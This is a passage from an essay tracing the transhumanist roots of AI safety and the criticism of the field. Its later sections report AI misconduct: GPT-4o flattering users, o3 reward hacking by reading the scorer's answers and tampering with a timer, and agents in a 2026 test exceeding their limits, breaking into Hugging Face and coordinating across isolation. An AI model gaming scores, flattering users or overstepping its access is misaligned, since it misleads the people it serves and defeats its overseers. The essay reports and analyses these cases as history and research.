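The paper was not wholly independent of MIRI either. Christiano, one of its authors, had attended MIRI's 2012 workshop and was still developing the result a year later, according to Open Philanthropy (2013). Two others, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had joined Karnofsky to discuss MIRI's strategy in 2013, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. These contacts don't show that MIRI persuaded them, and the paper's method came from machine learning,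 but half of its authors had heard the case for AI safety from the people who had been making it longest.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit company that would build advanced AI and share its benefits. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman had done so in February 2015. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. The two earlier recommendations are firmer evidence of influence, because Altman was teasing an opponent and writing seven years after the event.

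Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn, a major donor to MIRI, led the company's first large investment round, of $124 million. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy also funds, disclosed this conflict of interest when it interviewed him. These links show that money and advice reached Anthropic through people who had taken MIRI's warnings seriously, but not that the company's founders were transhumanists.

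With DeepMind, this made three leading laboratories with documented ties to the circle around the early mailing lists. Yudkowsky had wanted to persuade the people who might build superintelligence that it was dangerous. Some of them agreed, and saw the danger as a reason to build it themselves, because they expected to be more careful than others.

### Who works on AI safety now

Roytburg and Miller searched the papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified 2,874 of them as purely about safety. About 9,600 authors had written on safety but not on AI ethics, compared with the few hundred transhumanists who argued on the lists in the 1990s. The researchers sorted papers by keywords and then filtered them with a language model, so the total depends on which words they counted as safety. They did not ask anyone about uploading or cryonics, but most of these authors are probably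 not transhumanists, since a paper on robustness requires no opinion about the human future.

The older influence is stronger among people who worry about extinction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Much of the field's funding comes from donors tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, which also pays for most of Transformer, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. Academics long dismissed the community as fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Students have been less wary, and applications to one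 training programme rose about twentyfold in three years.

### The founders' later positions

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024, although interest in its subject had grown. According to FHI, Oxford's philosophy faculty barred it in 2020 from raising money or hiring, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom left the university. His book *Deep Utopia*, published that spring, asks what people would live for if superintelligence went well and solved their practical problems.

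Bostrom has since returned to the question he left open in 2002, of how much delay matters to people already alive. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) he sets future generations aside and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. An average person has perhaps 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they might live about 1,400 years. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

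On the same assumptions, a year's delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about one percentage point, because fewer than 1 per cent of people die in a year. Bostrom tentatively advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. The conclusion depends on ignoring everyone not yet born. *Astronomical Waste* counted them, and there he would have accepted a delay of millions of years to lower the risk by one percentage point.

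Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced in January 2024 that it had turned instead to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more intelligent than people. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for this publicly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers do not write a modern AI's goals but adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, and do not know what goals it will pursue once it is powerful. They propose banning anyone from running more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

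The proposal resembles the regulation that Hibbard put to a sceptical Yudkowsky in 2003. Yudkowsky used to think that a small team might solve the problem before anyone else built the machine. Without that hope, the old argument that regulators understand too little loses its force, because regulators can count chips without understanding Friendliness.

In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with the transhumanists, reports that More argued, as Yudkowsky had in 2000, that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help. Yudkowsky demanded near-perfect safety, while his opponents proposed several layers of imperfect safeguards. Four layers that each stop 90 per cent of failures would let only one in 10,000 through, but only if the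 layers fail independently, and a machine that could outwit one might outwit them all. Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said they might have invented the paperclip example.

Yudkowsky called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war. Bostrom had defended force against reckless states in 2002, but only where inaction would very probably end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks AI already meets that condition, but More and Sandberg disagree. They think the treaty would risk a war to keep a cure for ageing out of reach.

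## The dispute over the field's transhumanist inheritance

More and Sandberg think that Yudkowsky's fear of AI has turned him against the hopes he once shared with them. Other critics think that AI safety has always been part of transhumanism, and that the connection discredits it. These critics make separate claims about where the field's ideas came from, what one of its founders wrote in 1996, and how its members keep one another convinced. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others.

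### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement they now criticise, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in April 2024. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means mainly Goertzel's hope of spreading minds through space and re-engineering the universe. Rationalism means the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

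The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Gebru recalls that she wanted to write about eugenics and AGI but kept having to stop and list Bostrom's affiliations. Their argument has five steps:

1. The seven movements share people and donors. Bostrom, their main example, joined the Extropians, expects superintelligence, has close ties to effective altruists and helped to found longtermism.
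2. The movements share a picture of the future in which people redesign themselves, become digital and settle space.
3. Transhumanism, the "backbone" of the bundle, grew out of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the population by influencing who had children. From the 1970s a second wave looked to genetic engineering, and later to nanotechnology and AI.
4. People from these movements made AGI a goal of the AI industry and supplied money for it.
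5. The prejudices of the first wave survive among them, so the systems they build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by the research institute that Gebru founded, adds that the builders use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

The evidence for shared people and donors is strong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to the same lists, Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind, and Tallinn supported both MIRI and Anthropic. Torres is less reliable on details. They said in Truthdig that Goertzel "christened the term AGI in 2007", but a mailing list was already using the name in 2003. Torres also said that Bostrom expanded his definition of existential risk after a year to include utilitarian considerations, but *Astronomical Waste* repeats his 2002 definition word for word and adds a utilitarian argument for caring about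 such risks.

Shared leaders are also weak evidence about what ordinary members believe. If, to use an invented number, 200 of the roughly 9,600 authors who have published on AI safety were transhumanists, they could include every famous name in the field, and 98 per cent of the authors would still not be transhumanists. Globaia's guide to the paper similarly concedes that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

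The link to eugenics is real but too weak to support the argument. Julian Huxley, whose 1957 book gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom's own history of the movement includes among its forerunners the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who in 1923 looked forward to people controlling their own genetics. But the Extropians' principles and reading list draw much more on free-market economics, Drexler and Moravec than on eugenics. The Extropians were also hostile to the state, which put them at odds with the governments that had sterilised people by law.

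Torres answers that transhumanism is "liberal" eugenics, in which individuals choose for themselves, but that it would still restrict freedom in practice. Even without any law, if most parents paid for cleverer children, other parents' children might be unable to get good jobs. This is a serious objection to human enhancement, but it has little bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

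The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, so AI researchers did not need transhumanists to give them that goal. The transhumanists contributed urgency, some early money and a few founders of the leading laboratories.

Torres compiled a catalogue of shocking statements to show that old prejudices survive. It includes approving citations of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his writing on race and IQ. Bostrom's 2002 remarks about "dysgenic" pressures would also fit. The catalogue proves that some people in the field hold such views, but it can't show that the views are more common among them than among economists or software engineers, because Torres looked for bad examples and had no comparison group.

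### Association, disagreement and origins

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, is the fullest reply. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with its own ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will greatly influence the future and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers.

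But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing an ideology. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted the rest.

Torres regards the two camps as schools within one movement, differing mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That description is useful to a historian explaining why people in Silicon Valley talk about superintelligence at all, but much less useful to a legislator deciding whether to ban large training runs, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen would give her opposite advice.

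Torres also objects to how these movements reason about ethics. Yudkowsky once asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck in the eye, and concluded that the specks were worse. Brennan replies that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time to test their principles, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. This is a fair reply, but Brennan also says that effective altruists are unusual because they act on some conclusions that academic ethicists only discuss, which is a good reason for outsiders to examine their conclusions more closely than those reached in a seminar.

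Gebru remembers someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important cause, because so many people might live in the future. Brennan answers that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI soon. Anyone who thinks AI may kill everybody within 30 years has reason to act even if they give future generations no weight. Much of the dispute is therefore about facts rather than longtermism.

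An idea's origin cannot settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were all eugenicists, and researchers who measure racial bias in AI use methods that these men developed. Anyone can check an argument without knowing who first made it, including the argument that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction. That worry also has sources outside transhumanism. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it partly to Wiener and cybernetics, and Russell's work on machines that learn people's wishes grew out of computer science.

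The field's origins matter more for judgements that nobody can check, such as how to weigh possible extinction against definite harm to people now. They also affect how much weight outsiders should give to agreement among people who learned from the same author.

One of Gebru and Torres's objections to AGI does not depend on the history of transhumanism, and anyone who wants to build AGI has to answer it. They argue that engineers test a product for a definite use, which a system meant to do everything lacks. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because researchers can develop safety procedures for those. Developers can test a general system on thousands of tasks, but they cannot test it on all the uses that people will find for it.

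### Bostrom's 1996 email

In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, argued for blunt speech in a message to the Extropians list. His example was a crudely worded claim that Black people were less intelligent than white people, a sentence he said he liked and thought true. He added that he did not dislike Black people, but that most listeners would take the sentence as an expression of hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how it would sound to them.

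In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material, and he disclosed the message himself in an apology on his website. He called it disgusting, recalled that he had apologised within a day of sending it, and said it did not represent his views then or now. His statement about his views at the time is hard to reconcile with the message, in which he said he believed the claim. In the apology he also raised the question of whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and left it to people who knew more about the subject.

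Oxford condemned the views in the message and opened an investigation. Bostrom later published a passage from its outcome, dated August 2023, in which the university told him it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. His institute closed in April 2024. Its troubles went back to 2020, so the disclosure cannot have started them. The disclosure may have influenced the faculty's final decision against the institute, but the dates alone do not show this.

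Torres, who had found the message in the archive, took it as further evidence that eugenic thinking runs through the whole movement. Critics of the apology pointed out that Bostrom withdrew the slur more clearly than the claim about intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation, condemned his words, while members of its online forum disagreed about the apology. His defenders said that nobody should judge a man of 49 by what he wrote at 23, and that his arguments about AI do not depend on any view about race.

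The message is direct evidence of what Bostrom was willing to say in 1996, but much weaker evidence about the list, to which some 2,000 people wrote over the years. The replies would be more informative about the list, since they could show whether other subscribers objected to the claim, the wording or neither. To test Torres's wider conclusion, a researcher could collect every surviving post on race and intelligence, count how many authors took each side, and do the same for another mailing list of the period.

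### How the community sustains its beliefs

The special issue of *First Monday* also carried *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), whose argument does not depend on eugenics. Ahmed and colleagues asked how people concerned with AI risk develop and maintain their community. They treated it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

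They begin with an imaginary student who joins a university group and reads *Superintelligence*. She finds the online forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and joins a company that builds large language models. In the evenings she reads papers from the same forums on how to make these models safer. At each stage, the people she learns from already think that AI may threaten humanity. Later she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

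Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one coherent community, and that its recruiting and research both strengthen it. They also stressed the importance of its funding. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave grants to many of the community's organisations. The fund dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year, but the community carried on. Its members now work throughout the industry, academia and policy organisations, so Ahmed and colleagues expect its influence to last.

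Much of this would also describe any other young field. Physicists read the same unpublished papers, find jobs through their supervisors and compete for prizes, and these habits can sustain true beliefs as well as false ones. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with a similar one, so they cannot show that its practices distort its members' judgement.

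Two of the four activities can even work against a settled belief. A forecast that gives a date lets outsiders prove the forecaster wrong. Prizes can reward dissent, as when the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million in September 2022 for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI. Entrants still had to persuade the fund, and it collapsed before the contest closed.

The community's isolation is better established. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to AI safety, says that by working outside academia its researchers avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination, is isolated too. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one of the two fields. The editors of the special issue also question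 the neutrality of academic journals. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they argue that a small group of industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer-science publications.

### Transhumanism within effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a stronger claim about motive. Her working paper *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that the Extropians' libertarian politics had become a liability by the late 1990s. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. In her account, transhumanists then presented their aims as a humanitarian mission, promising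 first to save lives and later to prevent extinction. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's dangers early to protect it from attack.

She has good evidence of continuity. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether there was "anywhere else where a small donation would do more good". Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, argued in 2006 that curing it would save more lives than any other cause. That year Bostrom wrote a paper on human enhancement with Toby Ord, who later helped found effective altruism. But the movement also had other roots. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued since 1972 that people in rich countries should give much more to the distant poor, and GiveWell began by comparing ordinary charities.

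The dates count against Gleiberman's account of the motive. Bostrom gave his talk on extinction in April 2001, and Yudkowsky published his study of Friendly AI that June, so neither was following the advice Hughes gave in 2002. Yudkowsky also made the same warnings on SL4, whose members already shared his hopes and did not need a respectable cover story. MIRI now campaigns to stop the technology that, in her theory, its warnings were supposed to promote.

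Her theory fits Bostrom better, since in 2003 he wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible" while warning that it might kill everyone. She is also right that the movement worried about its image, as MIRI's change of name shows. She adds that "intelligence explosion" replaced "Singularity" because it sounded less fringe, although Good's phrase is older. To show that the talk of safety was a tactic, she would need letters or minutes in which its proponents gave one another different reasons from those they gave the public.

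### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of AI forecasting, claims that the Singularitarian movement "profoundly influenced" how many technical experts think about AGI. These experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether it will be good, but they all treat it as urgent and coming. The argument relies partly on the resemblance between their views and the movement's, but a researcher may hold the same views simply because she watched language models improve. Legg's 1998 messages to the Extropians list are better evidence of influence, but only of influence on him.

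In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) describes a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism in the study of existential risk, though he grants that the field is "not monolithic". He objects, with good reason, that Bostrom's definition of existential risk puts lasting technological stagnation in the same class as a nuclear holocaust. His argument that software with a fixed goal could not adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose" is less convincing, because Bostrom claimed only that power would be a useful means to almost any purpose.

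Other critics ask whose safety the field has in mind. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a notion that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety problem. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so an AI system could meet either document's standard of safety and fail the other's.

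In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) try to measure the consequences. They start from Gebru and Torres's account of the field's eugenic roots and from the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. Unlike most critics of the field, they said in advance which results would count against their expectations. They then used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025.

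Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Only 11 per cent of them mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Of the 254 papers the models found to focus on race, 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

The method produced part of this result. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so the models would normally classify a paper about racial discrimination by an AI system as ethics. The neglect also seems to extend beyond safety to most machine-learning research, whether or not it has any link to transhumanism. About 55 per cent of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences, leaving roughly 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven, or about one in 600.

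Silva and Oduro infer that safety research leaves out harm to Black people because of its intellectual roots, but their counts show only the omission. They themselves quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told *Rolling Stone* that replacement by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton had spent decades in mainstream research, so a person can have these priorities without coming from the transhumanist lists.

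### The complaint from transhumanists

Many transhumanists dislike AI safety, which is evidence against the view that it is transhumanism in disguise. In 2010 Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who built AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that there was a real danger but thought the institute's confidence was unjustified, and he complained that nobody there had written out a careful argument for the idea.

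Others object that transhumanists promised to use technology against ageing and death, yet some of the movement's best-known members now want to hold back the technology most likely to succeed. These critics can cite More's Proactionary Principle, but More and Goertzel have mostly disputed the size of the risk and have not accused anyone of betrayal.

Andreessen, who is closer to the accelerationists than to the old mailing lists, is harsher. In a passage quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. The paper treats this as a longtermist argument, but his examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which kill people now, and his reasoning is close to the case for haste that Yudkowsky made in 2000.

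Yudkowsky can answer that his aims have not changed. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would not deliver the cures transhumanists hope for, so whether he deserted their cause depends on how likely that outcome is. The charge of desertion matters even less to AI safety supporters who never held transhumanist hopes. In March 2026 protesters rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the race to build AI, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may achieve its goals only by attracting a broader public.

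### Documented and inferred descent

Critics and defenders often misunderstand each other because they treat several kinds of connection to transhumanism as one. A person can belong to a movement, take its money, adopt its beliefs or inherit its blind spots, and each of these leaves different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of AI safety came from the transhumanist movement | Documented in their own posts and in the records of their organisations | Little doubt remains about Bostrom and Yudkowsky |
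| Members and donors of that circle helped to start leading AI companies | Documented for DeepMind and Anthropic; for OpenAI, mainly public praise of Bostrom's book and a later remark by Altman | Letters between founders and investors from before each company began |
| Most safety researchers today hold transhumanist beliefs | Inferred from the beliefs of prominent figures | An anonymous survey about life extension, uploading and enhancement, which also questions other AI researchers |
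| Safety leaders adopted the language of risk to promote transhumanism | Inferred from similar aims; the dates count against it | Private papers that give different reasons from the public ones |
| The community's practices make its members overrate the danger | Inferred from how it recruits and rewards people | Interviews with recruits before and after they join, and with similar students who do not |
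| Safety research neglects racial harm because of its eugenic roots | Silva and Oduro measured the neglect and inferred the cause | A comparison of safety researchers who arrived through LessWrong or effective altruism with those who arrived through machine learning |

The comparison in the last row would be fairly easy to make, because many researchers have described in public how they entered the field. If those who came through the forums neglect present harms more than colleagues who do similar technical work, the transhumanist inheritance may still be affecting what the field studies. If both groups neglect those harms to a similar degree, the habits of machine learning researchers are a better explanation.

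## How the early claims compare with AI in 2026

Events have now tested some of the early claims, but many forecasts from the lists can't be checked because they named neither a date nor an event that outsiders would recognise. People who argued about when superintelligence would arrive rarely had a serious test for recognising it. At Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference, the software developer Marc Stiegler joked that he would call a system superintelligent once it could teach California politicians about supply and demand, according to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*.

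Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, argued that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century". Because of the words "might well", the claim is compatible both with its arrival in 2030 and with its absence in 2050. An October 1998 message to the Extropians list, *Re: QUICKIE PREDICTION NEEDED*, placed the meeting point of several technological trends "in and about 2025". AI's very rapid progress that year does not clearly confirm the prediction, because the writer was predicting the Singularity and also allowed for 2005. The writer also thought it ludicrous that the world might reach 2050 without either a Singularity or a catastrophe.

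Strict grading can change a forecaster's reputation. The blog post *futurist predictions* graded old forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and treated vague ones as unscorable. It found that Ray Kurzweil, the keynote speaker at the first Singularity Summit, was right about 7 per cent of the time.

### The dates

The claims in this table are specific enough to check. The uploading claim dates from June 1999, when Yudkowsky endorsed an estimate for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, assuming that progress continued at its current rate and no Singularity came first.

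| Claim | Made in | What had happened by October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | None existed in 2023 | Wrong |
| Vinge: not before 2005 and not after 2030 | 1993 | It did not come before 2005 | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008 | 1998 | IBM's Blue Gene/L did so in 2005 | Right |
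| Bostrom: a supercomputer reaches 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024 | 1998 | Summit, in Tennessee, did so in 2018 | Right |
| Bostrom: enough neuroscience by about 2012 to copy the brain's way of learning | 1998 | Neuroscientists still could not explain it fully | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: one uploaded person by about 2040 | 1999 | Nobody had uploaded a person | Open |
| Yudkowsky: superintelligence by 2010, as a target | 2000 | None existed in 2010 | Missed |

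Bostrom's hardware forecast is the clearest success. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers, put Summit at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in June 2018. That is a doubling about every 15 months since December 1997, midway between the two rates he had assumed. An IBM forecast that he reported in August 2000 was less accurate. The company expected its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second around 2005, but Blue Gene/L had reached only about a quarter of that by October 2005.

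Reaching Bostrom's high estimate for the brain in 2018 did not produce human-level AI, any more than reaching the low one had in 2005.

His claim about "the first third" of the century remains open until the end of 2033. It is hard to score because he later put the probability below 50 per cent, and a single outcome can't refute a forecast of, say, 40 per cent. A fair test would need many forecasts from the same person, to see whether events given a 40 per cent chance happened about 40 per cent of the time.

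Yudkowsky missed his 2010 target by a wide margin. His *Plan* listed 14 technical stages, from the first version of Flare to "Transcendence", but in early 2011 his institute was still doing preparatory work.

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, gave their best estimates of when people would have indefinite biological lifespans and when machines would eat asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so any estimate of an earlier year was wrong, though later ones may still prove right. Nobody could confirm that lifespans were indefinite until people had lived far longer than anyone has so far.

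More conventional experts did not necessarily make better forecasts. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 poll of 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies. Their median date for having the knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. If such a machine arrived in 2047, that date would be off by about as many years as Yudkowsky's date of 2010.

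### From hand-written minds to trained networks

Yudkowsky planned for programmers to design the parts of a seed AI, such as its feel for computer code, and for the AI to redesign them. Engineers instead build the leading systems of 2026 by writing a fairly short program that trains a large neural network on an enormous amount of human text, and the network's abilities develop during training. The engineers don't write the part that understands code, and they can't read it in the finished network the way they would read a program.

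Bostrom was closer to this method than Yudkowsky was. In 1998 he dismissed Cyc, whose staff typed in facts by hand, as unlikely to persuade sceptics, and he wanted methods that needed less human input. But he looked to neuroscience for them and thought backpropagation unpromising, partly because it needs a correction for every output of the network. He could not see where such detailed feedback would come from, except in narrow, well-defined tasks.

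Ordinary text turned out to supply the correct answers needed for training. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives each possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives 20 per cent to the word that actually follows and 50 per cent to a wrong one. The correct figures are 100 and 0, so training raises the first and lowers the second, in proportion to their errors of 80 and 50 points. A 400-word page provides about 400 such exercises, along with their answers.

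Bostrom's plan to raise an artificial brain like a child also implies a rough total for the computation required. Twenty years is about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, so at his high estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second, the upbringing would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest language models of 2023 took somewhat over 10²⁵ operations to train. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since his low estimate would give a total a thousand times smaller, but he was right that learning on this scale needed far more powerful machines than those of the 1990s.

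Some veterans of the lists doubt that this method will lead to superintelligence. Turing Church reports that Max More is sceptical that language models will produce it, or solve ageing, in the near future. His interviewer used to find the Extropians' dates unrealistic, but recent AI has made him more hopeful about all their technologies. Mindplex describes how present systems might help to build a "white box", an AI that reasons like a scientist and whose workings people can inspect. That could revive Yudkowsky's idea of a designed mind, with language models doing much of the designing, but the magazine's writer doubts it.

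Training on text weakens one of the early assumptions. The traffic controller in Yudkowsky's 2001 study might run over pedestrians because it had no concept that this was bad. A modern language model can explain why it is bad, describe how the victims' families would feel and discuss hard cases, because people have written about all of these, so developers did not have to define harm first. Such a system would also have little trouble telling a smiling person from a tiny smiley face, the example Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued over.

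Language models have made part of the problem easier. In 2001 programmers had to get a concept of human welfare into the machine before they could make it a goal. Now the network already contains a usable concept, and developers have to make the system act on it. The success of language models counts against anyone who expected a machine to become very capable while remaining ignorant of what people value. It does not refute Yudkowsky's later position, because he had foreseen that a superintelligence might know all about human morality and use the knowledge only to predict people.

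### Knowing the purpose and chasing the score

After training a network on text, developers usually train it further with rewards. Some rewards come from people's ratings, often through a second network trained to predict them, much as Hibbard proposed in 2004. Others come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Members of SL4 had argued that a machine trained this way might earn rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage.

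A mild example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the model had begun flattering users. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback from users. People tend to approve of answers that praise them, even when the advice is bad. Yudkowsky had asked in 2006 what would stop Hibbard's machine from building loudspeakers that chirped approval. GPT-4o instead got approval from its users by praising them.

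METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published clearer evidence that June in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one test, its researchers asked OpenAI's model o3 to make some code run faster. The model wrote code that searched the scoring program for the correct answer, returned that answer as its own and interfered with the timer. It cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of research tasks where it could see how the scorer worked, but in less than 1 per cent on a larger set of software tasks where it usually could not.

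The researchers also asked o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. A system's answers are imperfect evidence of what goes on inside it while it works, but this result is hard to explain as ignorance. The model could state the purpose of the task correctly and still produce code that defeated that purpose. Better knowledge of human values would not have prevented this, because training rewarded the model for its score.

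A more serious case followed in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents had a legitimate task with limits, and many of them exceeded those limits to get information about their score.

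These cases show that the SL4 worry was right about the kind of fault, but flattering users and breaking into a company are far less severe than replacing humanity with mannequins. Whether this kind of fault would lead to extinction is still an open question.

Reward hacking has so far given the kind of early warning that Yudkowsky counted on in 2001 and doubted in 2003. Developers saw it in weak systems, named it and began to look for it. This is good news about the faults they have found, but a system that successfully concealed its aims would not appear in the record, so the lack of recorded cases is poor evidence that none exist.

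### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler argues that work on AI safety, and more recently on AI welfare, suffers from "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. An animal has one body and one point of view, does one series of things, and descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so engineers could make them like animals but do not have to. Drexler adds that theorists invented even the rational agent of economic theory as an idealised person. He believes that the field has therefore neglected many ways of organising intelligence that might be both safer and more useful.

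Much of the early writing fits his description. The paperclip machine, the seed AI and the prisoner in Vinge's locked house are all single minds with lasting aims. A company today can run thousands of copies of one trained network at once, give each a different job and shut each down when it finishes, so there may be no single agent with a goal of surviving.

The argument for convergent subgoals does not depend on evolution, however, since any agent with a job to finish has a reason to avoid being shut down halfway. Companies also have a reason to build systems that pursue a goal over many hours, because customers will pay for finished work. Drexler's point is strongest against the claim that an AI must want to survive for its own sake, and as a criticism of researchers who study only one design, but it is less reassuring about the systems companies are choosing to build.

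The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. METR counted about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Only about 700 of them joined the attack, so the agents were not one mind with one plan. But dividing the work among many agents did not make it safe, because they could still find one another and cooperate.

### Is AI now improving itself?

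Speakers at Extro-5 contrasted a soft scenario with a hard takeoff. In the soft scenario, according to Reason magazine, superhuman intelligence emerges gradually from many systems that people have developed to enhance their own abilities, and it becomes part of existing arrangements.

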